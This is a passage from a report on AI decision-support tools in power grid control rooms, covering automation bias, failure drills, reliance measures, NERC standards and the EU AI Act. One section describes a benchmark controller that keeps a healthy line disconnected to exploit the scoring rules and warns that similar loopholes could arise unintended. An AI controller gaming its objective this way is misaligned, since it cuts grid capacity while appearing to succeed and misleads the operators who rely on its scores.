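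The project has prepared thoroughly for testing. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the European Commission's summary of progress to September 2025, lists 62 performance indicators, 12 scenarios, and protocols for measuring workload and trust. Bessa's slides from February 2026 schedule the integration of the parts at RTE for April. Neither the progress summary nor the outline of a September 2026 talk published by LF Energy (2026) gives results from trials with operators. The design of the assistant's warnings is promising, but without such results their effects are unknown.

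### Friction in an emergency

Operators may object that these steps slow them down when time is short. In the earlier example, redispatch took 20 of the 30 minutes allowed. A 30-second wait and a typed meter reading would take perhaps 45 seconds of the remaining 10 minutes. There is time to do that once, but if the tool makes a dozen recommendations in a row, the same steps take 9 minutes.

*Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) offers a good solution to part of this problem. The researchers listened to TenneT's operators think aloud in two sessions and found that time pressure rises and uncertainty falls as real time approaches, so they propose a different design for each stage. The day before, the operator compares several forecasts and tests whether a plan made for one also works for another. During the day,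 the operator prepares a set of plans to use in stages, and the system alerts the operator when conditions move outside a plan's limits. In real time, the operator narrows the problem to one area and gets a calculation in under five minutes that leads to a single plan.

Most of the thinking then happens when there is time for it. The weak point is the single plan made in real time, typically after an unexpected outage, when the data about which lines are in service is also most likely to be wrong. Koster and colleagues have the operator check the options against the most recent data, which doesn't help if that data contains the error. An automatic comparison with independent meters would take none of the operator's time unless it found a discrepancy.

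Designers can also put the delay where mistakes are hardest to undo. An action that is safe whichever source is right, such as postponing a planned outage, should take one click. The tool can reasonably require the operator to enter a reading before acting on advice to load a line more heavily or put a tripped line back in service.

### Taking the operator out of the decision

Some engineers would instead conclude from the evidence on over-reliance that the tool might as well act by itself, because approval adds delay and very little safety if a person approves nearly everything. Grids already work this way on short timescales, where relays disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second and nobody wants a person to approve it.

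Automatic controllers are also getting better. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) presents one that proposes many possible actions, simulates the next ten minutes for the most promising, and picks the one with the lowest combined penalty for overloads, wasted renewable energy and redispatch. It completed 189 of 208 test scenarios (91 percent) on a simulated grid, fast enough for real-time use. The 2021 winner completed 67 percent, although the grids and rules were different. Nineteen failures in 208 scenarios would be unacceptable on a real grid, but the test is deliberately harsh, with an attack due in each region about every 32 hours.

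The same controller shows why an operator is needed. One of its policies keeps a healthy line disconnected in each region, because under the benchmark's rules an attack doesn't start if one of the region's attackable lines is already disconnected. The researchers disclose this, and it is a legitimate way to win a competition, but on a real grid it would reduce capacity with no benefit. An automatic search could find a similar loophole in a badly written objective without anyone intending it, and an operator who saw a healthy line disconnected would ask why.

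Simulated grids also leave out contradictions between the tool and the meter, which this kind of automation would have to resolve. In the 2021 competition, the programs could observe the complete state of the grid at every step, so no meter froze and no switch was in a different position from the one in the model. A real control room would still have these contradictions without an operator, so the software would need its own rule for handling them. For example, it could compare the measured effect of each action with the effect it predicted, and stop and call a person if the gap was too large.

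That person would then need to be good at a job they rarely did. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* argues that operators of a more automated system need more skill, because only the hardest situations reach them, and recommends that they keep solving problems by hand. It also rejects a fully autonomous grid, arguing that only people can currently coordinate with others, explain a decision and answer for it. This argument is strong for a congestion plan for tomorrow afternoon, but weak for the last minutes before a voltage collapse, when the operator has no time to coordinate with anyone. Automatic load shedding at low voltage, which FirstEnergy lacked in 2003, needs only local voltage measurements and a simple rule, and it would work even if every AI tool in the control room was wrong.

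## Training crews and measuring their reliance

Warning operators that an AI tool can fail seems to protect them much less than letting them see it fail. The evidence comes from training experiments in Berlin that used the simulated life-support system described earlier. But the protection is narrow, because people who have seen a tool miss problems watch more closely for missed problems yet still accept its wrong diagnoses.

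### What trainees learn from a tool's failures

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey published one of these experiments, with 24 participants, in 2008. Participants who experienced rare failures of the aid during training checked it more thoroughly afterwards, but the training did not eliminate over-reliance.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, describes a similar experiment from 2006. Trainees who had received false diagnoses from the aid later checked its diagnoses more carefully than trainees who had only heard that it might fail. But while the aid showed no fault, the first group looked at the system no more often than the second.

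In their own experiment, Bahner and colleagues introduced the opposite failure, a missing alert. They warned all 23 engineering students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. About half then trained with an aid that reported and correctly diagnosed all ten practice faults. For the rest, the aid gave no alert for two of the ten, and the experimenter told these students which faults they had detected.

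In the 100-minute test that followed, everyone had the same aid. It gave no alert for the tenth and thirteenth faults, misdiagnosed the fourteenth, and handled the others correctly.

| Error in the test | Trainees who were only warned | Trainees who had seen missing alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the first fault without an alert | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second fault without an alert | 22% | 18% |
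| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The groups were very small (80 percent probably means 8 of 10 people), but a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1 time in 100. Trainees who had seen missing alerts also looked at more readings while nothing seemed wrong, about 19 a minute compared with 14.

The warned group improved sharply after the first missing alert in the test, so they learned from one failure what the others had learned in training. In a control room, that first failure could be a real overload, so it is much safer for operators to experience it in a simulator.

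The wrong diagnosis is more worrying. About three-quarters of participants followed it, even though the aid had already failed to report two faults in the same session and most participants had noticed at least one of these failures. Those who caught the error had checked 89 percent of the relevant readings on the first nine faults, compared with 49 percent among those who didn't.

Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function a tool has. Crews who use an alarm assistant that summarises alarms and suggests actions therefore need at least two kinds of drill, one in which the summary leaves out a crucial alarm and one in which the suggested action is wrong. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey report a matching result from the experiment with 88 students, where an early false diagnosis made people less likely to follow a later one.

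In the experiments, training on failures reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it, and 18 percent of the better-trained group still missed each fault without an alert. This is consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The experiments also do not show how long the benefit lasts, because the tests came within hours of the first failure. A control room that trains its crews on failures only once, when it installs a tool, is relying on an effect that nobody has measured over months.

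### A drill with a wrong tool and one right source

The earlier example of three parallel lines, one of them open for repair, would make a good drill. The instructor opens the line in the simulated grid but freezes the switch position and meter reading that the tool receives. The tool then produces wrong advice by itself, and the advice looks exactly as it would in service. If an instructor wrote the advice instead, operators might notice that it was fake.

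The instructor also decides which source will be right. If the meters on the other two lines keep updating, they contradict the tool. If the instructor freezes the meters on all three lines, a phone call from the repair crew is the only direct evidence that the line is open. A phone call mainly tests whether operators discount contrary evidence, a distant display whether they fail to look at it, and a familiar display whether they look at it without noticing what it shows.

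Crews also need drills in which the tool is right. If the tool were wrong in every drill, a crew that rejected all its advice would get a perfect score and learn to reject the tool's advice in the control room even when it was right.

| What the tool does | What the other source shows | Correct response | Error the drill can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises moving power onto the remaining lines | A field crew phones to say that one line is open | Reject the advice | Commission error |
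| Hides a transformer's cooling alarm | Oil temperature is rising on another display | Relieve the transformer | Omission error |
| Correctly warns of an overload | The line's meter is frozen at a safe value | Act on the warning | Under-reliance |
| Gives correct advice | Everything agrees | Follow the advice | Under-reliance or needless delay |

A two-hour session could include eight or ten pieces of advice from the tool, one or two of them wrong. The crew should know that the tool may fail, but not when. They should also have to handle ordinary phone calls, alarms and outage requests, because a crew with nothing else to do will check more than it would on a real shift.

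Before the session, the instructor writes down the correct action, the latest time it would work, and what counts as following the AI's advice. Otherwise, the instructor may later credit a crew with noticing the problem when it hesitated and then did the wrong thing. During the session, software can log which displays each operator opens, and the phone system can record calls, but someone in the room has to note when an operator first says that two sources disagree.

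Training crews and measuring their reliance on AI takes several kinds of expertise. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory uses a simulated control room, the Electricity Infrastructure Operations Center (EIOC), for training and research. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) lists a team with a professional trainer, a power systems security engineer and two human factors researchers. A small transmission company could hardly employ such a team, but it could share one with neighbouring companies.

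The debrief should begin before the crew learns whether the tool's advice was correct. The instructor can stop the simulation as soon as the crew has accepted or rejected the wrong advice, as Reichenbach and colleagues did. Each operator then writes down what the tool recommended, which other sources they looked at and what those sources showed. They should do this separately, because one confident colleague can change what the others remember. The instructor compares the answers with the log, then resumes the simulation so that everyone sees what the decision led to.

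An operator who never opened the meter display may need the reading on the same screen as the advice. One who opened it but remembers the wrong value could practise reading values aloud. If an operator took a phone call and decided the caller was mistaken, the instructor can usefully discuss with them which third source would have settled the matter. The operator may well have had a sensible reason for doubting the caller, in which case the instructor has found a gap in the procedure.

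Operators who rejected the wrong advice should answer the same questions. Some will have spotted the contradiction, but others may have rejected the advice because they dislike the tool, and would probably have rejected correct advice too.

### Practice without the tool

NERC's white paper on AI raises the question of whether an operator could keep the system running if the AI tool failed. A crew that could do so when the tool was introduced may not be able to three years later. In the life-support experiments, Manzey and colleagues found signs of this within hours. When they took the aid away, people who had used its most automated version had trouble returning to manual work, while those who had used less automated versions did not.

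There is little direct evidence from energy control rooms. An Aalborg University master's thesis, *Human-AI collaboration in Safety-critical Operational Decision-making* (2026), treats loss of skill as a risk for the organisation to manage rather than a failing of individual operators. This is sensible, since operators don't set their own training schedule. However, the thesis is based on interviews with only two energy practitioners and one AI security researcher.

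To detect a loss of skill, a control room needs to measure operators' performance before it introduces the tool. Suppose operators took 6 minutes to work out a redispatch by hand before they had an AI adviser, and take 11 minutes a year later. If the redispatch itself takes 20 minutes and leaves 10 for everything else, a crew that once had 4 minutes to spare would now be 1 minute late. Nobody would notice this on an ordinary day, because the tool would produce the plan in seconds.

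Regular sessions without the tool should preserve most of this skill. In some sessions, crews should start with the tool and lose it halfway through a problem, because a crew that knows in advance that the tool will be missing will have prepared. New operators don't have the manual skill yet, so they should learn it before they use the tool. Reichenbach and colleagues' participants had to diagnose faults by hand and pass a 45-minute test before they could use the aid, which would be a good rule for control rooms too.

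For some tools, the answer to NERC's question is no, however much the crew practises. Nobody can estimate the output of a million rooftop solar panels by eye. In such cases, the control room needs a simpler backup forecast and a rule for how much extra reserve to hold while using it. Operators should practise with the backup, since its errors are likely to differ from the main forecast's and be larger.

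### Four measures of reliance

Drills can provide four useful measures:

- The share of wrong advice followed is the number of wrong recommendations that operators acted on, divided by all the wrong recommendations they received.
- The share of right advice rejected is the same calculation for correct recommendations.
- The share of contradicting sources opened shows how much of the available evidence against the tool operators looked at.
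- Time to notice runs from the moment when contradicting evidence becomes available until an operator mentions it or acts on it.

The first two measures mean little separately, because a crew can avoid following wrong advice by rejecting everything, or avoid rejecting right advice by accepting everything. *From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) proposes similar measures taken from logs of people's actions, including how much more readily they accept correct advice than incorrect advice. A crew that accepts 98 percent of correct advice and 95 percent of wrong advice is hardly telling them apart.

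The share of wrong advice followed also includes mistakes that operators would have made anyway. Suppose the tool's advice is wrong in all 20 of an operator's drills, and the operator writes down a decision in each drill before seeing the advice. That first decision is right in 12 drills and contains the same mistake as the advice in the other 8. After seeing the advice, the operator switches to the wrong decision in 3 of the 12 and corrects none of the 8. This counts as following wrong advice in 11 of the 20 drills, or 55 percent, but the tool caused only 3 of those errors.

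*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies and describes measures that separate these cases. Relative self-reliance is the share of right decisions that people keep when the advice is wrong, here 9 of 12, or 75 percent. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong decisions that people correct when the advice is right. In the example, crews need training with the tool to address the 3 induced errors and ordinary training in running a grid to address the 8 shared mistakes.

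Asking operators to decide before they see the AI's advice is a form of cognitive forcing and may itself reduce over-reliance, so drills that use it may show less over-reliance than occurs on a real shift. A control room could use this method in some drills and show the advice immediately in the rest. Most of the research has the same weakness, since 20 of the 22 studies asked for a decision first. Twenty of the studies also tested mainly lay people.

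### Why trust questionnaires are not enough

A trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for a drill in measuring reliance. It measures an operator's attitude to the tool as a whole, while good reliance means accepting the tool's good advice and rejecting the rest. Two operators can both rate their trust at 7 out of 10 when one follows a tenth of the wrong advice and the other follows nearly all of it. Managers will still be tempted to use the questionnaire, because it takes ten minutes and a good drill takes days to prepare.

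People's reported trust can also differ from their behavior. Lee notes that people may report low trust and still follow advice under time pressure, or report high trust and ignore advice in critical cases. In the experiment with 88 students, trust recovered while checking stayed high, so a manager who saw only the questionnaire results would have wrongly worried about growing complacency. Questionnaires are still useful for finding out why operators avoid a tool, which logs don't record.

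The European project AI4REALNET has one of the most extensive evaluation plans for AI in control rooms, covering power grids, railways and air traffic. According to CORDIS, it aims to assess technical performance, robustness, safety, and the best balance between AI and human. The evaluation will run in two validation campaigns, according to the project's *Evaluation and test protocols*. CORDIS also reports that the project has programs that simulate equipment failures and cyberattacks, and that it measures how well a system recovers from them.

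These programs could be useful for drills if they corrupted the tool's inputs while leaving another source intact. Robustness indicators would show how often the tool fails then, and the planned measures of trust and workload would show how operators feel about it. The campaigns would also need a count of how often operators follow the resulting wrong advice. AI4REALNET (2026) plans to release all its results as open-source software, so control rooms outside the project could run such drills themselves.

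### How many drills are enough

A crew that never follows wrong advice in 20 drills could still have a high true error rate. If it followed wrong advice 14 percent of the time, it would have about a 5 percent chance of completing 20 independent drills without an error, because 0.86^20 is about 0.05. So 20 drills without an error show only that the true rate is below about 14 percent, with 95 percent confidence. For n drills without an error, the upper limit at the same confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

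| Drills without an error | Highest error rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

Twenty perfect drills can't show whether crews follow 14 percent of wrong recommendations or 1 percent, and the difference matters in practice. Suppose a tool makes ten recommendations in each twelve-hour shift, or 7,300 a year, and one in 500 is wrong. The crews then receive about 15 wrong recommendations a year. At 14 percent they follow about two of them every year, and at 1 percent they follow one about every seven years.

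Showing that the error rate is below 1 percent takes 299 drills with wrong advice if the crews make no errors, or 473 if they make one. A control room with 30 operators who each face four such drills a year would need two and a half years to reach 299, and the supplier would probably have changed the model by then.

Drills with the same people are not fully independent either, because someone who is careful in one is likely to be careful in the next. Suppose 15 operators do 20 drills each, and lasting differences between them account for a tenth of the variation in results. Those 300 drills then provide about as much information as 103 independent ones, so even a perfect record would only show that the failure rate is below about 3 percent. Spreading the same number of drills across more operators would provide more information.

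Drills alone are unlikely to prove that a control room's crews rarely follow wrong advice, but they can reveal a serious problem quickly. Three errors in 20 put the true rate between about 3 and 38 percent, which is enough to justify changes.

A control room needs many drills to find out whether a change in training worked. If better training cut the share of wrong advice that operators follow from 20 to 5 percent, the control room would need about 75 drills before the change and 75 after to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. Several control rooms with the same tool could reach that number in a year by running the same drills and pooling the results. The rate in real operations could still be higher than the measured one, because people in a simulator expect something to go wrong.

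### Monitoring in service

The control room produces far more data than the simulator. The simplest measure is how often operators accept the tool's advice, but this rate can be the same for a crew that catches the tool's errors and a crew that misses them. Suppose two crews each receive 3,000 recommendations, of which 30 are wrong, and both accept 97 percent.

| | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
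| Recommendations accepted | 2,910 | 2,910 |
| Right advice rejected | 66 of 2,970 (2%) | 87 of 2,970 (3%) |
| Wrong advice followed | 6 of 30 (20%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |

Crew B follows more than four times as much wrong advice, but its acceptance rate doesn't show this. To tell the crews apart, engineers have to find out afterwards which recommendations were wrong, for example by rerunning the calculation with corrected data. Randomly sampling accepted advice is inefficient, since only about one in 100 of Crew B's accepted recommendations would be wrong. It is better to start with cases where a meter reading, another program's output or a caller contradicted the tool. This will miss errthat nothing contradicted at the time, so a small random sample is still worthwhile.

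For each recommendation, the log should record the model version, the data it used, the operator's decision and how long that decision took. If the typical time to accept falls to three seconds for recommendations that take a minute to check, operators have stopped checking. A normal time is less informative, because an operator can open every display and take nothing in. When the grid is quiet, an instructor could occasionally ask operators who have just accepted a recommendation what a reading showed.

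A supplier's update can make much of this experience obsolete. Operators who have learned that a tool underestimates demand on cold holidays may keep correcting for it after the supplier has fixed the error. Running 299 new drills after each update is not feasible, but engineers can replay past disagreements and known failures through the new version and list the cases where its answer has changed. The crews then need a few drills on those cases, preferably before the new version goes live.

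Near-miss reports capture details that logs leave out, such as a phone call that made an operator reconsider. They should cover wrong advice that operators followed without harm as well as wrong advice they caught. A rise in reports after a new tool arrives may only mean that people are willing to write them. A fall is harder to interpret, because there could be fewer errors, or operators could be noticing or reporting fewer of them.

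A control room should also measure workload, both in the first weeks and afterward. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. A tool that saves time can create those conditions if management fills that time with other work. Suppose a tool saves an operator 100 minutes a shift, and properly checking its 40 recommendations takes 80. If management fills 90 of the saved minutes with outage paperwork, the operator has 10 left, enough to check five recommendations. The tool would still look successful because it saved time, and the operator would still be responsible for checking its advice.

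### Whose fault is a failed drill?

Operators could fairly object that all this makes them responsible for a tool that other people chose, designed and installed. A company can easily tell them to be vigilant, then point to that instruction after an accident. Bahner and colleagues' results support the objection, since a warning alone helped their trainees so little.

Training, like a warning, can shift blame onto operators if they are the only ones who have to change afterwards. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes the problem to users, technical design and organisations. Drill results can help separate these causes. If 9 of 12 crews fail the same drill, the display, the procedure or the staffing is probably at fault, and retraining the crews would be a poor response. Extra practice makes more sense when one operator fails a drill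 that nearly everyone else passes.

The results therefore have to reach the people who buy the tools and decide how many operators are on shift. The Aalborg thesis suggests starting even earlier, since it found that operators form their trust in a tool before it is deployed and that training can help only once the organisation is ready. If a manager introduces a tool as practically infallible, the crew may learn to trust it too much, and later drills will have to correct that.

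Operators will still need training when conditions improve, because no display can show whether a caller is looking at the right line. A control room also has to be able to take an operator off the desk for failing repeatedly where others succeed. But if every failed drill goes into a personnel file, operators will treat the simulator as an exam, check everything while they are in it, and report fewer near misses on the real grid.

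## What operating standards and law require

NERC's standards, which became mandatory after the 2003 blackout, limit what an operator can do. The relevant ones don't mention AI, and none specifies what a control room should do when an AI tool's output conflicts with a meter reading. The European Union's AI Act has requirements on automation bias, but they apply only to tools it classes as high-risk and start on December 2, 2027.

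### NERC's standards and a doubtful meter

NERC uses "Transmission Operator" for a company and "System Operator" for the person at the desk. NERC's *TOP-001-6* requires the company to monitor its equipment for breaches of operating limits and to ensure that a Real-time Assessment takes place at least every 30 minutes. The assessment covers the grid's present state and what would happen if something failed. NERC's definition of the assessment, which NERC (2021) reproduces, allows a third party to provide it. An AI supplier could therefore do the work, but the company would remain responsible for it.

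In the earlier example, an AI tool estimates a line's flow at 610 megawatts, the meter reads 760, and the limit is 700. Under TOP-001-6, the company must start its plan for relieving the line once a breach is identified in its monitoring or assessment. The meter is part of that monitoring, and the standard makes no exception for a lower AI estimate. But whether a breach has been "identified" is partly a matter of judgement. An operator who decides that the meter is broken can conclude there is no breach, and the requirement doesn't specify how much evidence that decision needs.

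TOP-001-6 also requires companies to operate to "the most limiting parameter" when operating limits differ. In 2003, this would have ruled out FirstEnergy's higher limit for the Sammis–Star line. The requirement covers only conflicting limits, not conflicting figures for the flow. PJM's rule of acting on the more conservative result covers conflicting flow figures, but other control rooms don't have to adopt it.

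Two more standards, TOP-010-1(i) and its counterpart for reliability coordinators such as MISO, IRO-018-1(i), cover the quality of information. According to FERC's 2016 order, they require companies to show operators how good their data and analysis are, to correct poor quality, and to notify operators when the alarm system fails. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) lists mismatches with real-time data among the possible criteria for judging an analysis. The 150-megawatt gap in the example is a mismatch of this kind.

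But this requirement covers only analysis that the company uses in its Real-time Assessments. If a company calls its AI tool advisory and runs the official assessment on older software, the requirement doesn't apply to the tool, however much operators rely on it. This is probably the biggest gap in the standards, because most of the AI tools now being tested are advisory.

| Situation | What the NERC standards require | What they leave open |
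|---|---|---|
| The meter is above the limit and the AI tool is below it | Start the plan for relieving the line once monitoring identifies a breach | How much evidence an operator needs to reject the meter |
| Two companies use different limits for one line | Operate to the stricter limit | What to do about different flows |
| An estimate used in the assessment doesn't match the meters | Judge the quality of the analysis and show it to operators | How large a gap is acceptable, and any tool outside the assessment |
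| The alarm program stops | Notify operators | An AI filter that is running but hides an important alarm |

The alarm requirement directly addresses FirstEnergy's failure. The monitor can be a "heartbeat" or "watchdog" program that repeatedly checks whether the alarm program is working. Such a program could have warned FirstEnergy's operators soon after 14:14.

TOP-001-6 requires companies to give their operators the authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of monitoring and assessment tools. If an AI tool counts as one of these, a supplier shouldn't be able to take it down for an update during a storm without the operators' approval. Companies must also report unplanned outages of such tools that last 30 minutes or more, but this doesn't cover a tool that keeps running and gives wrong results.

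The rules for backup data links have a similar gap. The standard requires companies to have redundant, separately routed equipment for exchanging data with other organisations, and to test it every 90 days. This applies only to equipment inside the primary control centre, so it would not prevent the frozen substation link in the earlier example.

A company can use computer logs of when its assessments ran to prove that it carried them out, but the logs can't show that anyone understood the results. NERC has endorsed guidance on doing an assessment after losing contingency analysis or the whole EMS. The guidance was written for an earlier version of TOP-001 and covers missing tools, which are easier to recognise than a plausible wrong answer.

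### When European law treats a grid tool as high-risk

Under the European Union's AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if its supplier intends it to be a safety component in the management and operation of electricity supply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote the definition of a safety component in July. The term now covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and components whose failure would endanger them. According to the regulation's introduction, a system intended solely for user assistance, performance optimisation or efficiency has no safety function.

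The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) adds that the company using the tool must have been identified by its government as critical under a separate law on essential services. A national transmission operator is an obvious candidate, so for most control rooms the classification depends mainly on what the tool is for. The draft, which isn't binding, gives these examples for electricity.

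| AI tool | High-risk? | The draft's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on critical functions such as grid stability | Yes | Listed as an example of a safety component |
| Detects anomalies for a human operator to check | No | It only enriches the operator's decision |
| Warns the control centre of a coming outage | No | It is one precaution among several and does not act by itself |
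| Forecasts demand | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Forecasts imbalances between supply and demand | No | There is no direct link to harm |

A supplier would probably struggle to tell the first two tools apart reliably, because both look for anomalies while the grid is running and leave the decision to a person. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission states that human involvement can't change whether a system's purpose puts it in the high-risk category, though it can help a supplier show that a tool qualifies for a separate exemption for narrow or preparatory work. Yet the Commission excludes the second and third tools largely because a human operator is involved.

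The reasoning about outage warnings also doesn't account for omission errors. The draft correctly notes that a false warning doesn't create an outage, but a missed warning can contribute to one, as FirstEnergy's missing alarms did in 2003. The Commission excludes imbalance forecasts even though it acknowledges that a malfunction could affect grid stability.

The draft's examples don't include GridOptions or similar congestion advisers. A supplier could argue that such a tool optimises flows and so isn't a safety component. A regulator could reply that its purpose is to prevent overloads. The supplier might then point to the relays that disconnect an overloaded line, since the draft takes backup protection into account. But those relays don't protect the rest of the grid, as the 2003 cascade showed. The regulator could also cite the wording about components whose failure endangers people,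 though the draft interprets "safety component" more narrowly than that.

Many in the industry want a narrow category. Eurelectric (2025), which represents European electricity companies, asked the Commission to exclude "supportive or peripheral algorithms" and warned that a broad interpretation would add to compliance work. The concern is reasonable, because that work could delay useful forecasting tools. The law firm McCann FitzGerald calls the resulting test "a narrow gateway" in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

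If advising a person keeps a tool out of the high-risk category, its supplier is also exempt from the rule on automation bias. Yet tools that only advise people are the most likely to cause over-reliance, since a tool that acts by itself takes effect whether or not anyone believes it.

### Article 14 and the power to override

Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The article also mentions automation bias by name and requires that they be able to remain aware of it, particularly when a system provides information or recommendations for a human decision. Under Article 26, the company using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary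 competence, training, authority and support.

A paragraph in the supplier's manual might address Article 14's awareness requirement, but it would probably do little to reduce over-reliance. In Bahner and colleagues' study, a warning alone protected trainees much less than seeing the aid miss faults. Article 14 also requires effective oversight and suitable interfaces, and a display that shows the tool's value beside the meter reading would be a much better way to comply.

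*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), by the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, criticises this division of duties. The awareness requirement falls on suppliers, but automation bias also depends on the work setting, which they don't control. In a control room, the supplier can't decide how many people work at night or how much outage paperwork they have. Article 26 partly covers this by requiring support, but it doesn't specify how much time an operator needs for checking.

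The July regulation postponed these duties from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, for systems that are high-risk because of their use, including those in electricity supply. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, so a supplier that sells its first copy in November 2027 can keep selling the same design without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if they were exempt.

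A supplier that retrains an exempt model will therefore have to judge whether the change is significant. This gives suppliers a reason to leave an old model alone, even if it no longer matches the grid.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act already requires suppliers of AI tools, and the companies that use them, to take measures to support AI literacy among their staff. This duty covers every AI tool in a European control room, including forecasting tools. The European Union softened it in July, and companies no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. A short course could probably satisfy the duty, but drills in which the tool fails would do more for safety.

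### Official advice and New York's audit

Other official documents on AI in control rooms give advice. NERC's white paper, with its warning about stovepiping, is one of them.

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computer systems, such as SCADA, that run physical equipment. The agencies advise companies to keep people responsible for safety and to make sure the equipment can run safely without the AI. They also warn that staff who depend on automation may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and they are very sceptical of letting language models make safety decisions. The advice is sensible and agrees with the evidence on practice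 without the tool, but it is written for every industry with physical equipment, so it can't settle questions such as how long a grid operator should spend on a doubtful meter.

Great Britain is outside the AI Act. Its energy regulator, Ofgem, published *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* in May 2025 as guidance on good practice in governance, risk and staff competence. The guidance doesn't create new obligations, and companies such as NESO remain bound by their licences and general safety law whether or not a decision involved AI.

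The New York state auditors' warning about utilities' growing dependency on AI can put pressure on a regulator, but unlike a reliability standard, it isn't binding on operators. A utility or grid operator can also depend on AI without over-relying on it. For example, NESO depends on its solar forecast, which is sensible as long as it has a backup and enough reserve.

### Is the operator's final say a good safeguard?

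Article 14 and most control rooms rely on the same safeguard, a trained person who can reject the tool's advice. The case for this safeguard is strong. Operators get information that no software receives, such as a repair crew's phone call. They can recognise advice that meets the tool's objective but makes no sense, like keeping a healthy line disconnected. Someone must also be able to cut off customers within minutes, and an operator who had to obey the tool could not do that if its advice was wrong.

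*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green, argues against relying on legal requirements for human oversight. Green examined 41 such policies and found that people are generally unable to provide the oversight expected of them. He also found that the policies make it easier to adopt flawed algorithms and shift responsibility away from those who chose them. Green would require an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works before it uses an algorithm.

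The tool in the earlier example makes 7,300 recommendations a year, about 15 of them wrong. If grid operators followed 20 to 75 percent of the wrong ones, the range in the life-support experiments and similar studies, they would follow roughly 3 to 11 a year and veto the other 4 to 12.

Operators also reject good advice. If they rejected 1 percent of correct recommendations, that would be about 73 a year. The veto would then be worthwhile only if following incorrect advice did at least 6 times as much damage as rejecting correct advice, or about 18 times as much if operators caught only 4 errors. That is easily true of advice to put more power on a line but may well be false for overload warnings.

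These numbers are a good reason to add safeguards besides the operator, but not to remove the operator. If an automatic comparison with independent meters caught 90 percent of the wrong advice that operators would otherwise follow, the 3 to 11 errors a year would fall to about one or fewer. Operators could also be required to get a second person's agreement before rejecting an overload warning, which would protect against the opposite error of rejecting a correct warning.

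Green's evidence also comes largely from government decisions about individuals, such as those in criminal justice, where the official often has no independent way to check the algorithm. A grid operator can check a tool against meters, neighbouring operators and field crews, and often learns within minutes whether an action worked. Operators may be better overseers than Green's argument implies, but nobody has measured this, and Green's demand for evidence seems right for control rooms too. A company that tells its regulator that an operator will catch the tool's errors should be able to produce drill results that support the claim.

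### Who answers when the advice is wrong

If an operator follows an AI tool's advice to put more power on a line and the line exceeds its limit, the grid company is responsible for any breach of NERC's standards. No requirement in NERC's TOP-001-6 excuses a company because its software was wrong, and the standards don't bind the software supplier unless it is also a registered grid company. The company may be able to recover some of its losses from the supplier, depending on their contract.

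The people who receive the operator's instructions have little power to stop the error. A power plant must carry out an instruction from the grid operator unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. Plant staff can phone back with a question, but a suspicion that the instruction came from bad AI advice is not grounds for refusing it.

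If the operator instead overrides a correct overload warning, the legal position depends on how the company uses the tool. If the warning is part of the Real-time Assessment, the assessment has identified a breach of an operating limit, and the company has probably violated the standard by not starting its plan. Ignoring a tool that is only advisory may not itself be a violation, but the company would still have to answer for any breach its own monitoring had detected.

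For high-risk tools in Europe, the AI Act will make the supplier responsible for the design and instructions, and the company using the tool responsible for how it uses it and whom it puts in charge. Fines for breaching these duties fall on companies, not individual employees, and can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

The EU's new product liability rules apply to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026, and they cover software, including AI. Someone injured by a defect in an AI tool could claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. These rules protect individuals, so a grid company could not use them to recover the cost of a damaged transformer.

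The law is mostly about companies, but an operator may care more about having to explain a decision to their employer. An operator who overrides an approved tool and is wrong has to defend a personal judgement, whereas one who follows it can say that the company's own software recommended the action. This gives operators a reason to follow advice they doubt, even if they have full legal authority to reject it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a related problem the "moral crumple zone", in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails.

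A company can remove much of this pressure by judging operators on what they did with the evidence they had. It should support operators who followed the procedure for contradictions, or who followed the tool after a proper check, whether the tool turned out to be right or wrong. Otherwise, operators may protect their careers by making choices that put the grid at greater risk.
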